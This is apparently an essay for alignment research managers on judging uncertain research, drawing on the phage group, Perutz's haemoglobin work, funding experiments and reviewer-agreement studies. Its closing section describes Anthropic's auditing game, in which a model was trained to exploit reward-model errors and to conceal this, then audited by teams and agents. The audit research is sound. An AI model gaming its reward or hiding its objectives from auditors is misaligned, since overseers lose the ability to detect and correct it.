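Luria and Delbrück first checked that their counting method was not producing the variation. Ten samples from a single culture gave an average of 16.7 resistant colonies and a variance of 15, about what chance would predict. When they grew ten separate cultures, the counts ranged from 10 to 183, with an average of 62 and a variance of about 3,500. The theory that the virus caused resistance had predicted a variance of about 62.

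The mutation theory did not fit perfectly either, since the counts usually varied even more than it predicted. But its rival was wrong by a factor of more than fifty, so biologists could reject it without an agreed measure of progress in biology. Kwa wants alignment researchers to aim for this kind of result.

The experiment also gave the field a new way to measure mutation rates. In a later set of 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant bacteria. If mutations happen at random, with an average of *m* per culture, the share of cultures with none should be *e*^(−*m*), so a share of one third gives an *m* of 1.1. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, from which Luria and Delbrück calculated roughly three mutations per billion cell divisions. A second method, based on the average number of survivors, gave a rate about five times higher, so the first measurements were crude. Greenspan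 and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that biologists still use a refined version of the method.

A manager who visited Luria while his counts were fluctuating would have seen a project that could not reproduce its own results. The useful question then was what each theory predicted about the fluctuations. The pair with the new definition of hidden aims could take the same approach. They could work with someone who prefers the usual definition and look for a pattern across many models, not necessarily an average score, that the two definitions predict differently.

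### Sharing a system without sharing a score

The phage treaty and DARPA's speech evaluations both made different laboratories' results comparable. Speech researchers had to agree on the right answers and on how to count errors, while phage researchers only had to agree on which viruses and bacteria to use. They could do that while disagreeing about what a gene was, and even about which questions mattered.

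A shared system lets laboratories build on each other's findings, even on questions nobody had thought of when they made the agreement, whereas a shared score only shows who did best at a task chosen in advance. A shared system is also harder to game, because there is no number to raise. But the system itself doesn't show a manager whether anyone is making progress. The phage group needed Delbrück, the seminars and the summer meetings for that.

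Alignment researchers could reach an agreement like the phage treaty sooner than they could agree on a progress metric. Several groups could study the same few openly available models, or the same model organisms, and publish everything they learned about them. The team working on reward hacking and the pair with the definition could both use these models, even though no single score would make sense for both projects.

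### What the choices hid

All seven of the treaty's phages kill the bacteria they infect. Some other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium for many generations, a condition called lysogeny, which nobody could discover by studying T1 to T7. André Lwoff of the Pasteur Institute in Paris met the group in 1946 and "swallowed everything with enthusiasm", according to the National Academy of Sciences, but he never took the course. He began working on lysogeny in about 1949, with different bacteria, and his laboratory became one of the most important in the field. The group was fortunate that he stayed friendly without adopting its phages.

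Many bacteria have a defence called CRISPR, which can store a piece of an invading virus's DNA and use it to recognise the virus next time. This is resistance acquired through contact, the explanation Luria and Delbrück rejected in 1943. Greenspan and Kukan point out that strain B, the bacterium they used, happened to have no working CRISPR system, and that the results might have been much harder to interpret if it had. Biologists have also found that stress can raise the rate at which bacteria mutate, which *What is mutation?* treats as a serious qualification to the idea that mutation is independent of the environment. Luria and Delbrück claimed to have proved their conclusion only for their own virus and bacterium, and wrote that whether it was the general rule remained to be seen.

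Delbrück's disbelief also had drawbacks. According to *Happy birthday Max Delbruck* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), he often denounced findings that turned out to be correct. One was Seymour Benzer's report of a mutation that altered the body clock of fruit flies. Later work on the gene won a Nobel Prize. Benzer had known Delbrück for more than twenty years when he heard Delbrück's verdict, and he ignored it, but a new student might well have dropped the project.

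## The Cambridge Laboratory of Molecular Biology: decades on one problem

Unlike Max Delbrück, who chose viruses that gave him results within hours, Max Perutz, a chemist from Vienna, chose a problem that took 22 years. In 1937 he began taking X-ray pictures of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, at the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge University's physics department. Proteins run the chemistry of living cells, but nobody knew what one looked like. Perutz and his colleagues calculated a first rough structure of haemoglobin in September 1959. The Medical Research Council (MRC), Britain's public funder of medical research, paid for most of the work in the last twelve of the 22 years. In 1962 his group moved into a new MRC building, the Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB), whose scientists had shared nine Nobel prizes by 2013.

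Perutz's goal was clearer than most goals in alignment research, because everyone agreed that success meant a map of the molecule. But for 16 years he had no method that could produce one, and his supporters had to decide whether he was getting any closer.

### The missing half of the data

A crystal scatters a beam of X-rays into a pattern of spots on film. Each spot records one wave, and adding up all the waves produces an image of the molecule. The darkness of a spot shows the height of its wave but not the position of the crests, which crystallographers call the phase. Half the information needed for the image is therefore missing, as Perutz (1962) explained in his Nobel lecture, *X-ray analysis of haemoglobin*.

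With small molecules, crystallographers could guess an arrangement of atoms, calculate the spots it would produce and adjust the guess. According to Bonolis, in *Research Profile*, they had solved structures of up to about 100 atoms by 1937, while the repeating unit of a haemoglobin crystal has about 12,000. Guessing the phases was hopeless too. Sydney Brenner, a biologist who later joined the group, points out that even in certain flat views of the molecule, where each phase can only be plus or minus, 400 spots would leave 2^400 combinations.

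A heavy atom can supply the missing sign. Suppose a wave has a height of 100, and a mercury atom at a known position adds a wave of +20. If the height with mercury is 120, the original sign was plus; if it is 80, the sign was minus. In three dimensions the phase can be any angle, so one heavy atom leaves two possible angles, and a second in a different place shows which is right.

Crystallographers had known this method since the 1930s and used it on small molecules. Physics World's *The Cavendish Laboratory and structural biology* (2003) reports that early tests on proteins were unpromising, and people came to believe that one heavy atom would make no measurable difference among thousands of light ones. In *50 Years of Protein Structure Analysis*, Strandberg, Dickerson and Rossmann (2009), who worked on the project as young researchers, recall that Perutz found the mistake by measuring how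 strongly haemoglobin scattered X-rays. The figure was surprisingly low because the waves from the light atoms mostly cancel out.

Mercury has a much larger relative effect because the waves partly cancel. Imagine a molecule of 5,000 atoms with seven electrons each. If all their waves lined up, their combined strength would be 35,000, and mercury's 80 electrons would change it by about 0.2%. If the waves are out of step at random, their typical combined strength is only 7 × √5,000, or about 500, and mercury can change it by up to 16%.

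In 1953 Perutz's colleague Vernon Ingram attached mercury to haemoglobin, and Perutz crystallised it and took a picture. The spots were in the same places as before but slightly lighter or darker, which was what he needed. He fetched Lawrence Bragg, the head of the Cavendish, while the film was still wet.

### True and false signs of progress

A supporter who followed the project would have seen results every few years. The table gives their resolution in ångströms; neighbouring atoms in a molecule are one to three ångströms apart.

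| Date | Result | Did it bring the structure closer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Diffraction pictures with detail down to 2–3 ångströms | Yes, but nobody could turn them into an image |
| 1949 | A map of distances between atoms, and a model based on it | No, the model was wrong |
| About 1950 | Models of how a protein chain coils | No, Linus Pauling in California found the right one |
| Before 1953 | A flat image, made by varying the salt in the crystals | No, nobody could interpret it |
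| 1953 | Mercury changes the spots measurably | Yes, it solved the phase problem in principle |
| 1957 | John Kendrew's rough structure of myoglobin, a smaller protein | Yes, it showed that the method worked on a whole protein |
| 1959 | Haemoglobin at 5.5 ångströms | This was the first structure |

The sharp spots in the 1938 pictures showed that the atoms had a definite arrangement, at a time when many scientists still thought of proteins as shapeless. But even better pictures could not supply the phases.

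Perutz's 1949 result looked the most like an answer and was the most misleading. He had measured thousands of diffraction spots to calculate a Patterson map, which gives the distances between atoms without needing phases but leaves a lot of room for interpretation. He concluded that the protein's chains ran in parallel bundles inside a shape like a hat box. In 1950 Francis Crick, his new doctoral student, told a seminar at the Cavendish that most of the field's methods could never produce a structure. According to the National Library of Medicine, he approved only of the heavy-atom method. Bragg accused Crick of "rocking the boat", but Perutz accepted the criticism.

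Crick had asked whether each method could supply the missing information, a question that a supporter who knew no crystallography could also have asked. The manager of the pair who have a new definition of hidden aims can ask it too. Improving a detector's ability to find planted aims is rather like getting a sharper diffraction picture. The improvement may be necessary, but it can't show how many other aims the detector misses.

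Perutz's confidence would have been a poor guide. He and others expected proteins to be regular, and thought that one structure would largely explain the rest. Both beliefs were wrong, but *Perutz, Max Ferdinand*, a biographical entry, suggests that researchers might have given up without them. His reaction to other people's results was more informative. When Pauling published the alpha helix, a coiled chain, Perutz realised that it should produce a spot nobody had reported, tilted his specimen and found it. Crick (2002), in *Max Ferdinand Perutz*, says the Cambridge group's own attempts at the chain looked "a mess".

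Kendrew made faster progress by choosing an easier protein. He explains in his Nobel lecture, *Myoglobin and the Structure of Proteins*, that he wanted a protein that was small, plentiful, easy to crystallise and not already under X-ray study elsewhere. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, is a quarter the size of haemoglobin. Once Perutz had the heavy-atom method, Kendrew used it to overtake him. The two structures also provided a check on each other, because each of haemoglobin's four chains turned out to fold much like myoglobin's single chain.

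### Why Bragg and the MRC kept paying

Bragg had worked out the structure of common salt with X-rays as a young man, and the idea of extending his method to the molecules of living cells excited him. He also had a strategic reason to support this work. After the war, atomic physics needed larger machines and teams than Cambridge could easily provide, so he backed two new uses of physics, protein structure and radio astronomy. Both succeeded, but if one had failed, he would still have had the other.

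Weaver's Rockefeller Foundation had paid Perutz from 1939. By 1947 his and Kendrew's temporary grants had nearly run out, and the university offered no help. Bragg took Sir Edward Mellanby, the head of the MRC, to lunch at his club. Perutz recalls in *Dr. M. F. Perutz* that Bragg described a "treasure hunt with only the remotest chance of success". Even success might not help medicine for a very long time. Mellanby agreed to pay £2,550 a year for five years, which covered Perutz, Kendrew and two assistants.

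Bragg's honesty probably made it easier for the MRC to be patient, since he had promised nothing that could be disproved in the next few years. But when the five years ended in 1952, a strict reviewer would have found a discredited model, a failed attempt at the protein chain and an image nobody could interpret. Harold Himsworth, who had succeeded Mellanby, kept funding the work, and the mercury picture came the following year.

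Himsworth asked for little in return. In *The Medical Research Council, Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, Perutz (1996) writes that he reported directly to Himsworth instead of to a committee, and that the MRC's staff saw helping as their main job. Himsworth could also judge the unit by results other than its work on haemoglobin. Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA there in 1953, and Hugh Huxley, another member, helped discover how muscles contract.

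The MRC committed large sums only after the evidence was much better. In 1956 Perutz thought of asking for a laboratory but doubted that his case was strong enough, because nobody had yet solved the structure of a protein. In 1957 Kendrew produced his first structure, experiments elsewhere supported Watson and Crick's account of how DNA copies itself, and Fred Sanger, who had worked out the amino acid sequence of insulin, agreed to join. Perutz sent the MRC a report on the field and a plan for a building. The council approved the proposal on the day he presented it.

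### How Perutz ran the laboratory

In the late 1950s a Soviet delegation came to see how Perutz had planned his successful unit. He showed them a shabby prefabricated hut, and one visitor asked where he worked in winter. The delegation had expected to hear that he had assembled two mathematicians, two physicists, two chemists and so on. They were disappointed to learn that the unit had grown haphazardly and that people did what interested them.

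In the new building, Perutz chaired a governing board with Crick, Kendrew and Sanger instead of serving as director. The board rarely met and never directed research. It tried to attract talented young people, keep them and give them freedom, so recruitment was its main decision about science. Perutz kept working at the bench, which he thought set a good example and raised morale. Physics Today's *In praise of egalitarianism* (2013) reports that a single administrator looked after the laboratory until 1973.

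He believed laboratories often fail because their scientists don't talk to one another, so he put a good deal of thought into getting people to talk. His wife Gisela ran the canteen for more than 20 years, and people met there for coffee, lunch and tea. Groups shared instruments, which saved money and forced them to speak to one another. His office door opened straight onto the corridor, and one foreign visitor walked in and gave him a lecture despite being told it was not a good time.

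Researchers got much of their feedback from colleagues. Crick started an annual week of seminars for the whole laboratory and dominated it with searching questions. Hugh Pelham arrived as a young group leader and later became director. He writes in *Building for the future* (2013) that his greatest ambition was for the laboratory's "intimidating intellectuals" to take him seriously, and that they took "an alarmingly close interest" in his work.

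Senior people did steer research, though usually by suggestion. When the LMB was considering Greg Winter for a permanent post in the 1980s, Sanger, who headed the division, remarked that Winter would fit in better if he applied his new methods to antibodies instead of enzymes. Winter did, and his work led to important medicines. A suggestion made in those circumstances is hard to ignore, so the "free hand" had limits, as it did at Bell Labs.

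### The 2024 study

Luka Gebel, Chander Velu and Antonio Vidal-Puig examined the LMB's management in *Nature* in 2024. They read its archive, including records of management meetings and outside assessments, and interviewed senior scientists inside and outside the laboratory. King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024) and the Cambridge Institute for Manufacturing's *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs* describe their findings.

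The LMB keeps its groups small and gives them overlapping expertise, so it can move people to new work fairly quickly. Groups make their own decisions about scientific resources, but an executive committee controls the money for major technology. When several groups want the same equipment, their request gets priority, which gives them a reason to plan together.

The study describes a loop in which researchers who share a new instrument notice new questions, and those questions lead to better instruments. Perutz's unit had done this early on, when it hired an engineer, Tony Broad, who designed an X-ray tube with a beam ten times stronger than any on the market. Perutz thought the first protein structures depended on that tube. The LMB later had its own mechanical and electronic workshops, which Perutz said let people work faster there than anywhere else he knew.

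The LMB also judges people in an unusual way. It has no strict publication targets for tenure, gives more weight to long-term potential than to citations, and considers whether other groups in the laboratory take up the tools a team develops. An alignment organisation could easily copy this last criterion, for example by asking how many other teams use the pair's set of models with planted aims. But colleagues can all adopt a tool that misleads them. Protein crystallographers commonly used Patterson maps when Perutz was drawing wrong conclusions from them. The maps only became useful a few years later, for locating heavy atoms.

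King's College London describes the LMB as having a "fail fast" approach, in which it reviews projects every five years and may end them. Five years is short only by this laboratory's standards, but a reviewer applying the approach strictly in 1952 would still have had a good case for stopping Perutz's project, which made the laboratory famous. The approach can only work if reviewers can tell a stuck project from a hopeless one, and the study's list of management practices doesn't include an explanation of how they do that.

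### Talent, money and luck

The study shows how one very successful laboratory worked, but it can't show that the laboratory's management caused its success, because it doesn't compare the LMB with laboratories that had the same habits and achieved little. Vidal-Puig first wrote about the subject for a business-school course on business models, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *How Cambridge collaboration spurs breakthroughs* (2024). The senior scientists he and his colleagues interviewed had some reason to view their own management favorably.

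Talent is a strong rival explanation for the laboratory's success. Sanger had done the work for his first Nobel prize before he joined, in a university department without Perutz's canteen. Once the unit was famous, able people wanted to come, and they might have done well under many kinds of manager. But Perutz deserves some credit for the early recruits, because Crick and Watson were unknown when they arrived.

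Luck mattered as well. Mercury happened to attach to haemoglobin without disturbing the crystal, but it did not attach to myoglobin, so Kendrew had to search for other atoms. Computers also arrived in time for Kendrew's detailed structure of myoglobin, which required about a quarter of a million measurements and five billion additions and subtractions, too many to do by hand. Perutz could hardly have planned on computers in 1937, and he distrusted them at first.

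Specialists at the time would probably have advised against the project. Kendrew's official supervisor, who ran crystallography at the Cavendish, thought protein crystallography was hopeless. He was wrong about haemoglobin, but people who make such judgements are often right. Dorothy Hodgkin, who helped take the first good X-ray picture of a protein in 1934, took a safer course. She solved penicillin and vitamin B12 before she solved insulin, so her supporters saw finished results along the way.

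The case shows at most that patience was necessary for this particular result. Ending the funding in 1952 would have prevented the result, or at least left it to another laboratory.

### What became harder

When Pelham wrote as director in 2013, the LMB was much larger, but more than 80% of its money still came from the MRC in five-year blocks, with almost £170 million for 2012 to 2017. Groups had no rigid budgets, so he could move money as the science required. The MRC reviewed the laboratory as a whole, which gave everyone an interest in their colleagues' success.

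He worried that governments increasingly wanted quick, measurable returns. He thought this led managers to avoid risk and set fixed targets, an approach poorly suited to long, difficult projects. Institutes that pay their overheads from grants have less freedom and may struggle when the grants end. Perutz had complained in 1996 that demands for "accountability" were overloading directors with paperwork. He also admitted that the laboratory was as productive as ever, which suggests that light administration mattered less than he thought, or that the damage takes longer to appear.

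Both men had an interest in defending the LMB's funding, but they identified a real difficulty. Mellanby could decide over lunch to gamble on four people because the sum was small. A government that spends £34 million a year on one laboratory will want to know what it is getting, and calling the research a "treasure hunt" is unlikely to satisfy it.

An alignment group could adopt much of Perutz's method at little cost and without anyone's permission. Its manager could keep doing research, share computing between teams and hold a week of seminars that everyone attends. The 22 years on one problem are much harder to copy, because haemoglobin was the same molecule in 1959 as in 1937, while the AI models that the pair study may be obsolete within a year. If the manager gives them five years, it would be sensible to check every few months whether their question still matters, even if they have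 no new results to report.

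## What measured comparisons show about judging and funding uncertain research

The Medical Research Council was patient with Perutz and he succeeded, but one success can't show how often patience works. That requires comparing patient funders with impatient ones and counting the failures of both, which economists have done for American biologists. Other researchers have measured how reliably experts can pick good work.

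### Long terms and a forgiving first review

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding leading life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, supports people rather than projects. It appoints scientists for five years at a time, is fairly lenient at the first review, and winds down its support over two years if it drops them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, mostly pays for specific projects for three to five years, and the money stops if it doesn't renew the grant.

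The economists followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s, and 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on grants like those from the NIH. They weighted the second group to resemble the first before the appointments, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that an appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. They also counted flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. They estimated that an appointment increased these by 35%, so a manager who tracked only flops would have concluded that the appointments were doing harm.

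The institute didn't choose these scientists at random. It tries to pick people who are about to do their best work, and its judges may have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show. An appointment also brings money and prestige, which attract good students. The result is decent evidence for being patient with people who have already done excellent research, but it provides little evidence about newcomers. A manager who meets a team every week can still copy the lenient first review by telling the team that early results won't decide whether the project continues.

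### The lemonade stand

Manso also helped test this kind of patience in a laboratory experiment with random assignment. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), people ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that sold well in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The school was the most profitable location, but only with a very different recipe, so people who moved there could easily lose money at first.

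| How people were paid | Share of first ten rounds spent away from the business district | Share who ended at the school | Average profit per round, in the game's currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% | 96 |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds only | 82% | 80% | 111 |

Freedom to explore worked better when people knew that their results would eventually count. People on the fixed wage could explore without losing pay, but they explored less carefully. Only 55% kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds.

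Two more groups had the same late-profit contract, but their game would end if they earned too little in the first ten rounds. One of these groups was promised compensation for being stopped. Among those whose game continued, only 45% finished at the school without the promise of compensation, and 65% with it. This difference is less certain because it leaves out everyone whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso counted everybody's location after the first ten rounds, chance could explain the gap between the two groups. But the threat of being stopped clearly discouraged exploration, which fell from 82% of early rounds to 47% without compensation and 59% with it.

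Anyone could pass the ten-round test by staying in the business district. Interim targets in research can often be met the same way, without trying anything new. If the team working on reward hacking has to show a higher score every week, it will probably keep refining whatever already raises the score. The manager could ask each week what the team tried and learned, and evaluate the score later.

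The experiment is only a rough guide to how large such effects would be in research. Each session took about an hour, every round ended with an exact profit, and there was a best answer to find. An alignment team may explore for two years and find that there was no such answer.

### How far reviewers agree

A funder willing to wait for results still has to choose which researchers to support. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality in their scores or their written comments. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* quotes Pier as saying that each reviewer was very consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they converted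 weaknesses into scores. One might treat three weaknesses as routine while another treats them as fatal.

Discussion made grant reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it did not make their decisions more repeatable across panels. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. The department heads at Bell Labs who debated until they agreed on a single merit ranking may also have reached a result that another group would not have reproduced, since no second group ever ranked the same staff. A manager who wants several opinions on a project should therefore collect them in writing before anyone discusses it.

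*When zero may not be zero* raises a good statistical objection to the finding of no agreement, which is that reviewers will often appear not to agree at all if researchers test them only on top-quality proposals. The usual measure of agreement is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. Suppose the variance in proposals' merit is 1 and the variance in reviewers' errors is 3. Reliability is then 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25. If removing the weaker proposals cuts the variance in merit to 0.2, reliability drops to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 3), or about 0.06, although the reviewers are just as accurate as before.

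This makes the reviewers look better, but it doesn't help a manager much. Someone choosing between two respectable alignment projects has already ruled out the weak ones, and reviewers do worst with the kind that remain.

Larger studies suggest that agreement is low but not zero. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used scores from 412 scientists on 48 proposals, all of which the NIH eventually funded, some only after revision. They estimated that the average score of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers, or at least 17 for scores of a proposal's significance. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could all count papers and past grants. Relying on those counts would make their scores more consistent, but not necessarily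 more accurate.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). Their sample avoids the problem of looking only at winning applications. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, which statisticians commonly call good.

Training reviewers or correcting for harsh ones, as many organisations would try to do, would probably do little to reduce this disagreement. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, and adjusting every reviewer's scores for harshness would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Subject specialists disagreed about 15% more than panel members did, perhaps because they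 noticed more things to argue about.

Some funders report much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European fellowship programme, found that experts' scores were generally very close. But close scores aren't always useful. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers' scores were closest together also had the lowest reliability, because its applications all got similar marks. If every reviewer gives every project five out of seven, they agree perfectly, but the manager can't use their scores to choose between projects.

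### Ten projects and one grant

Suppose a manager can fund one of ten projects, each with a real merit that nobody can see. Four reviewers score all ten, typically with errors of about 15 points. A single reviewer's reliability is then about a quarter, similar to the Norwegian figures.

| Project | Real merit | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
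| A | 65 | 59 | 63 | 67 | 76 | 66 |
| B | 60 | 62 | 44 | 76 | 36 | 55 |
| C | 56 | 40 | 67 | 32 | 62 | 50 |
| D | 53 | 64 | 77 | 42 | 37 | 55 |
| E | 51 | 27 | 67 | 57 | 75 | 57 |
| F | 49 | 55 | 25 | 60 | 51 | 48 |
| G | 47 | 71 | 36 | 41 | 45 | 48 |
| H | 44 | 60 | 50 | 28 | 60 | 50 |
| I | 40 | 29 | 42 | 64 | 29 | 41 |
| J | 35 | 33 | 29 | 33 | 29 | 31 |

A manager who asked only Reviewer 1 would fund G, which actually ranks seventh. Reviewer 2 would choose D, Reviewer 3 B and Reviewer 4 A, but all four put J near the bottom. Averaging their assessments puts A, the best project, first.

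Averaging won't always work this well. If merit and errors both follow bell curves and a single reviewer's reliability is 0.25, the project that one reviewer rates highest will on average be half as far above the typical project as the best of the ten is. Averaging four reviewers' scores raises this to about three quarters, but averaging twelve raises it only to about nine tenths.

Averaging can't remove an error that the reviewers share. Suppose A is an unfamiliar kind of project and every reviewer marks it down by 15 points. Its average falls to 51 and the manager funds E. With a thousand reviewers, A's average would settle at 50, below B's every time, and the manager would be more confident in the wrong choice.

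Weekly meetings help in a similarly limited way. Fifty meetings give a manager far more information than a reviewer gets from reading a proposal once, and they average out bad moods and disappointing weeks. But all fifty opinions come from one person. If the manager has always thought that definitions are a waste of time, another meeting with the pair who have a new definition of hidden aims won't correct that, but one outside opinion might.

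### The penalty for novelty

Reviewers may well share a dislike of unfamiliar projects. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 142 researchers to review about 15 each of 150 short proposals. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so 33 new pairs would give a share of 50%. The researchers ranked the proposals by this share, from least to most novel, and used the rank as their measure of novelty. After adjusting for factors such as the applicant's publications and the proposal's length,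 they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, on a scale from 1 to 10. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this difference. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

Very novel ideas may simply be worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule this out, because they assigned reviewers at random but could not do the same with novelty, and nobody knew the proposals' true quality. If some of the penalty for novelty is a mistake, asking more reviewers won't fix it. A manager with discretion might fix it by favouring proposals that divide reviewers, as ARPA-E managers did.

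The study's other main result is better supported because it depends on the random assignment. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts see more of a proposal's faults. A manager who sees a team every week is very close to its work and knows about its failed runs and awkward results. Another group's project, known only from a two-page summary, will tend to look better than it should. Before cancelling the team's project to fund the other group's, the manager could spend a day with that group and hear about its failures too.

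### Two committees, the same papers

Finished research should be easier to judge than a proposal. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested how consistently its papers are judged by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 26% of 166 papers. In 2021, when the conference was several times larger, they disagreed on 23% of 882. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

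These figures make the committees look more consistent than they were, because both rejected most papers. For every 100 papers in the 2021 test, each committee accepted about 23, and the other committee rejected about half of those.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who organised the 2014 test, later checked the papers' citation counts. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they report that reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

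Grant reviewers show much the same pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* applied a hypothetical funding cut-off to the scores from pairs of reviewers. The pairs agreed on the verdict for more than 80% of the poorer applications, but only about a third of the top-scoring ones. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, found that among 102,740 funded grants that had scored in the best fifth, scores poorly predicted how often other researchers cited the resulting papers. Citations are a crude measure of good research, but nobody has suggested a better one that works for 100,000 grants.

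So a manager can put some trust in colleagues' agreement that a project is bad, but much less in their ranking of the good ones. Forscher and colleagues raise the possibility that funders could draw lots among proposals that pass a basic test of soundness. A manager would rarely want to choose at random between two sound projects, but could reasonably choose by something easier to judge, such as which one costs less to try for three months.

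### Predicting results before the experiment

Most of these studies compare reviewers with one another or with citations. A more direct test is to ask people to predict an experiment's result and then check it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, did this for AI research. The task was to predict which of two ideas with the same goal had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Experts in natural language processing were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A language model trained on past results and allowed to search the literature got 64.4% of the same questions right. That comparison used only a few dozen questions, but the system also got 77% right on a much larger set.

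Untrained models did no better than chance on the larger set. They dated from early 2025, and current models are far more capable, so these scores probably understate how much AI could help a manager now.

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2025), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave neuroscience experts and language models two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result. Experts picked the real one 63% of the time, while language models averaged 81%. This task is easier than a manager's, because the abstract describes a finished study that somebody thought worth publishing.

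In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues compared expert ratings of research ideas with ratings of the finished projects. In earlier work, experts had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si's team then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either AI-generated or human ideas, and each spent more than 100 hours on the work. When other experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing whose ideas they were, scores for the AI-generated ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones, and the AI's advantage disappeared. Many of the problems with the ideas appeared only when researchers tried to carry them out.

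This favours small trials over longer discussions of a proposal, and running such trials is where a manager who reviews the work weekly has the biggest advantage over a grant reviewer. The manager can also test their own research taste by writing down a prediction before each experiment and checking it afterwards. One prediction a week makes about 50 in a year. If the manager gets 37 of 50 even-odds questions right, luck is a poor explanation, since guessing by coin flip would score that high less than once in a thousand attempts. If the manager gets 28 right, the team has little reason to defer to their hunches.

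The reward-hacking team could start such a record next week, because it runs experiments all the time. The pair with the definition would first have to find something to predict, such as which models with planted aims their detector will miss.

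## Anthropic's alignment audits and the dispute over progress metrics

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to give one part of alignment research, alignment auditing, the kind of score that DARPA gave speech recognition. In an alignment audit, researchers examine a model for hidden flaws, usually before its developer releases it. They also try to find out why the model behaves as it does, because a model that understood its tests could pass them for the wrong reasons.

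Nobody can grade an audit of an ordinary model, because there is no list of the model's hidden objectives to check the findings against. Anthropic solved this problem by deliberately training a hidden objective into a model.

### The 2025 auditing game

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret objective, and four other teams tried to find it. The objective concerned reward models, which are AI systems that imitate human ratings to score a chatbot's answers during training. The first group invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the chatbot about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47.

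The chatbot also exploited mistakes that its training had not covered. These habits had nothing in common except the chatbot's belief that reward models rated them highly, so the researchers could be confident that it was doing whatever it thought would score well. At first it readily disclosed this, so they trained it not to.

The four teams knew nothing about how the first group had trained the model. They investigated freely for a while, then received one of the 52 habits. They had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams that succeeded could search a sample of the training data, and they found the small set of documents that described the 52 mistakes. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

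On the best team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active features until one pointed to mistakes by reward models. Anthropic found the documents just as easily by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence. The autoencoder was more useful when an auditor started from a suspicious omelette recipe, for which a text search returned only more recipes. A manager who knew that the team had won but hadn't seen the comparison would have overestimated the tool's ability to extract a model's secrets.

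Four teams are too few to compare methods, and real training data may not include documents that explain what is wrong with a model. Participants also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

### Marks's proposal

In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three of them, including one that found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. An agent can start afresh every time, so researchers could repeat an audit many times and vary its tools.

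Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on both projects, thought this ability to compare tools was by far the most important result. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), he proposed that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that make an auditing agent succeed more often on a standard set of tests. The success rate would be the field's progress metric.

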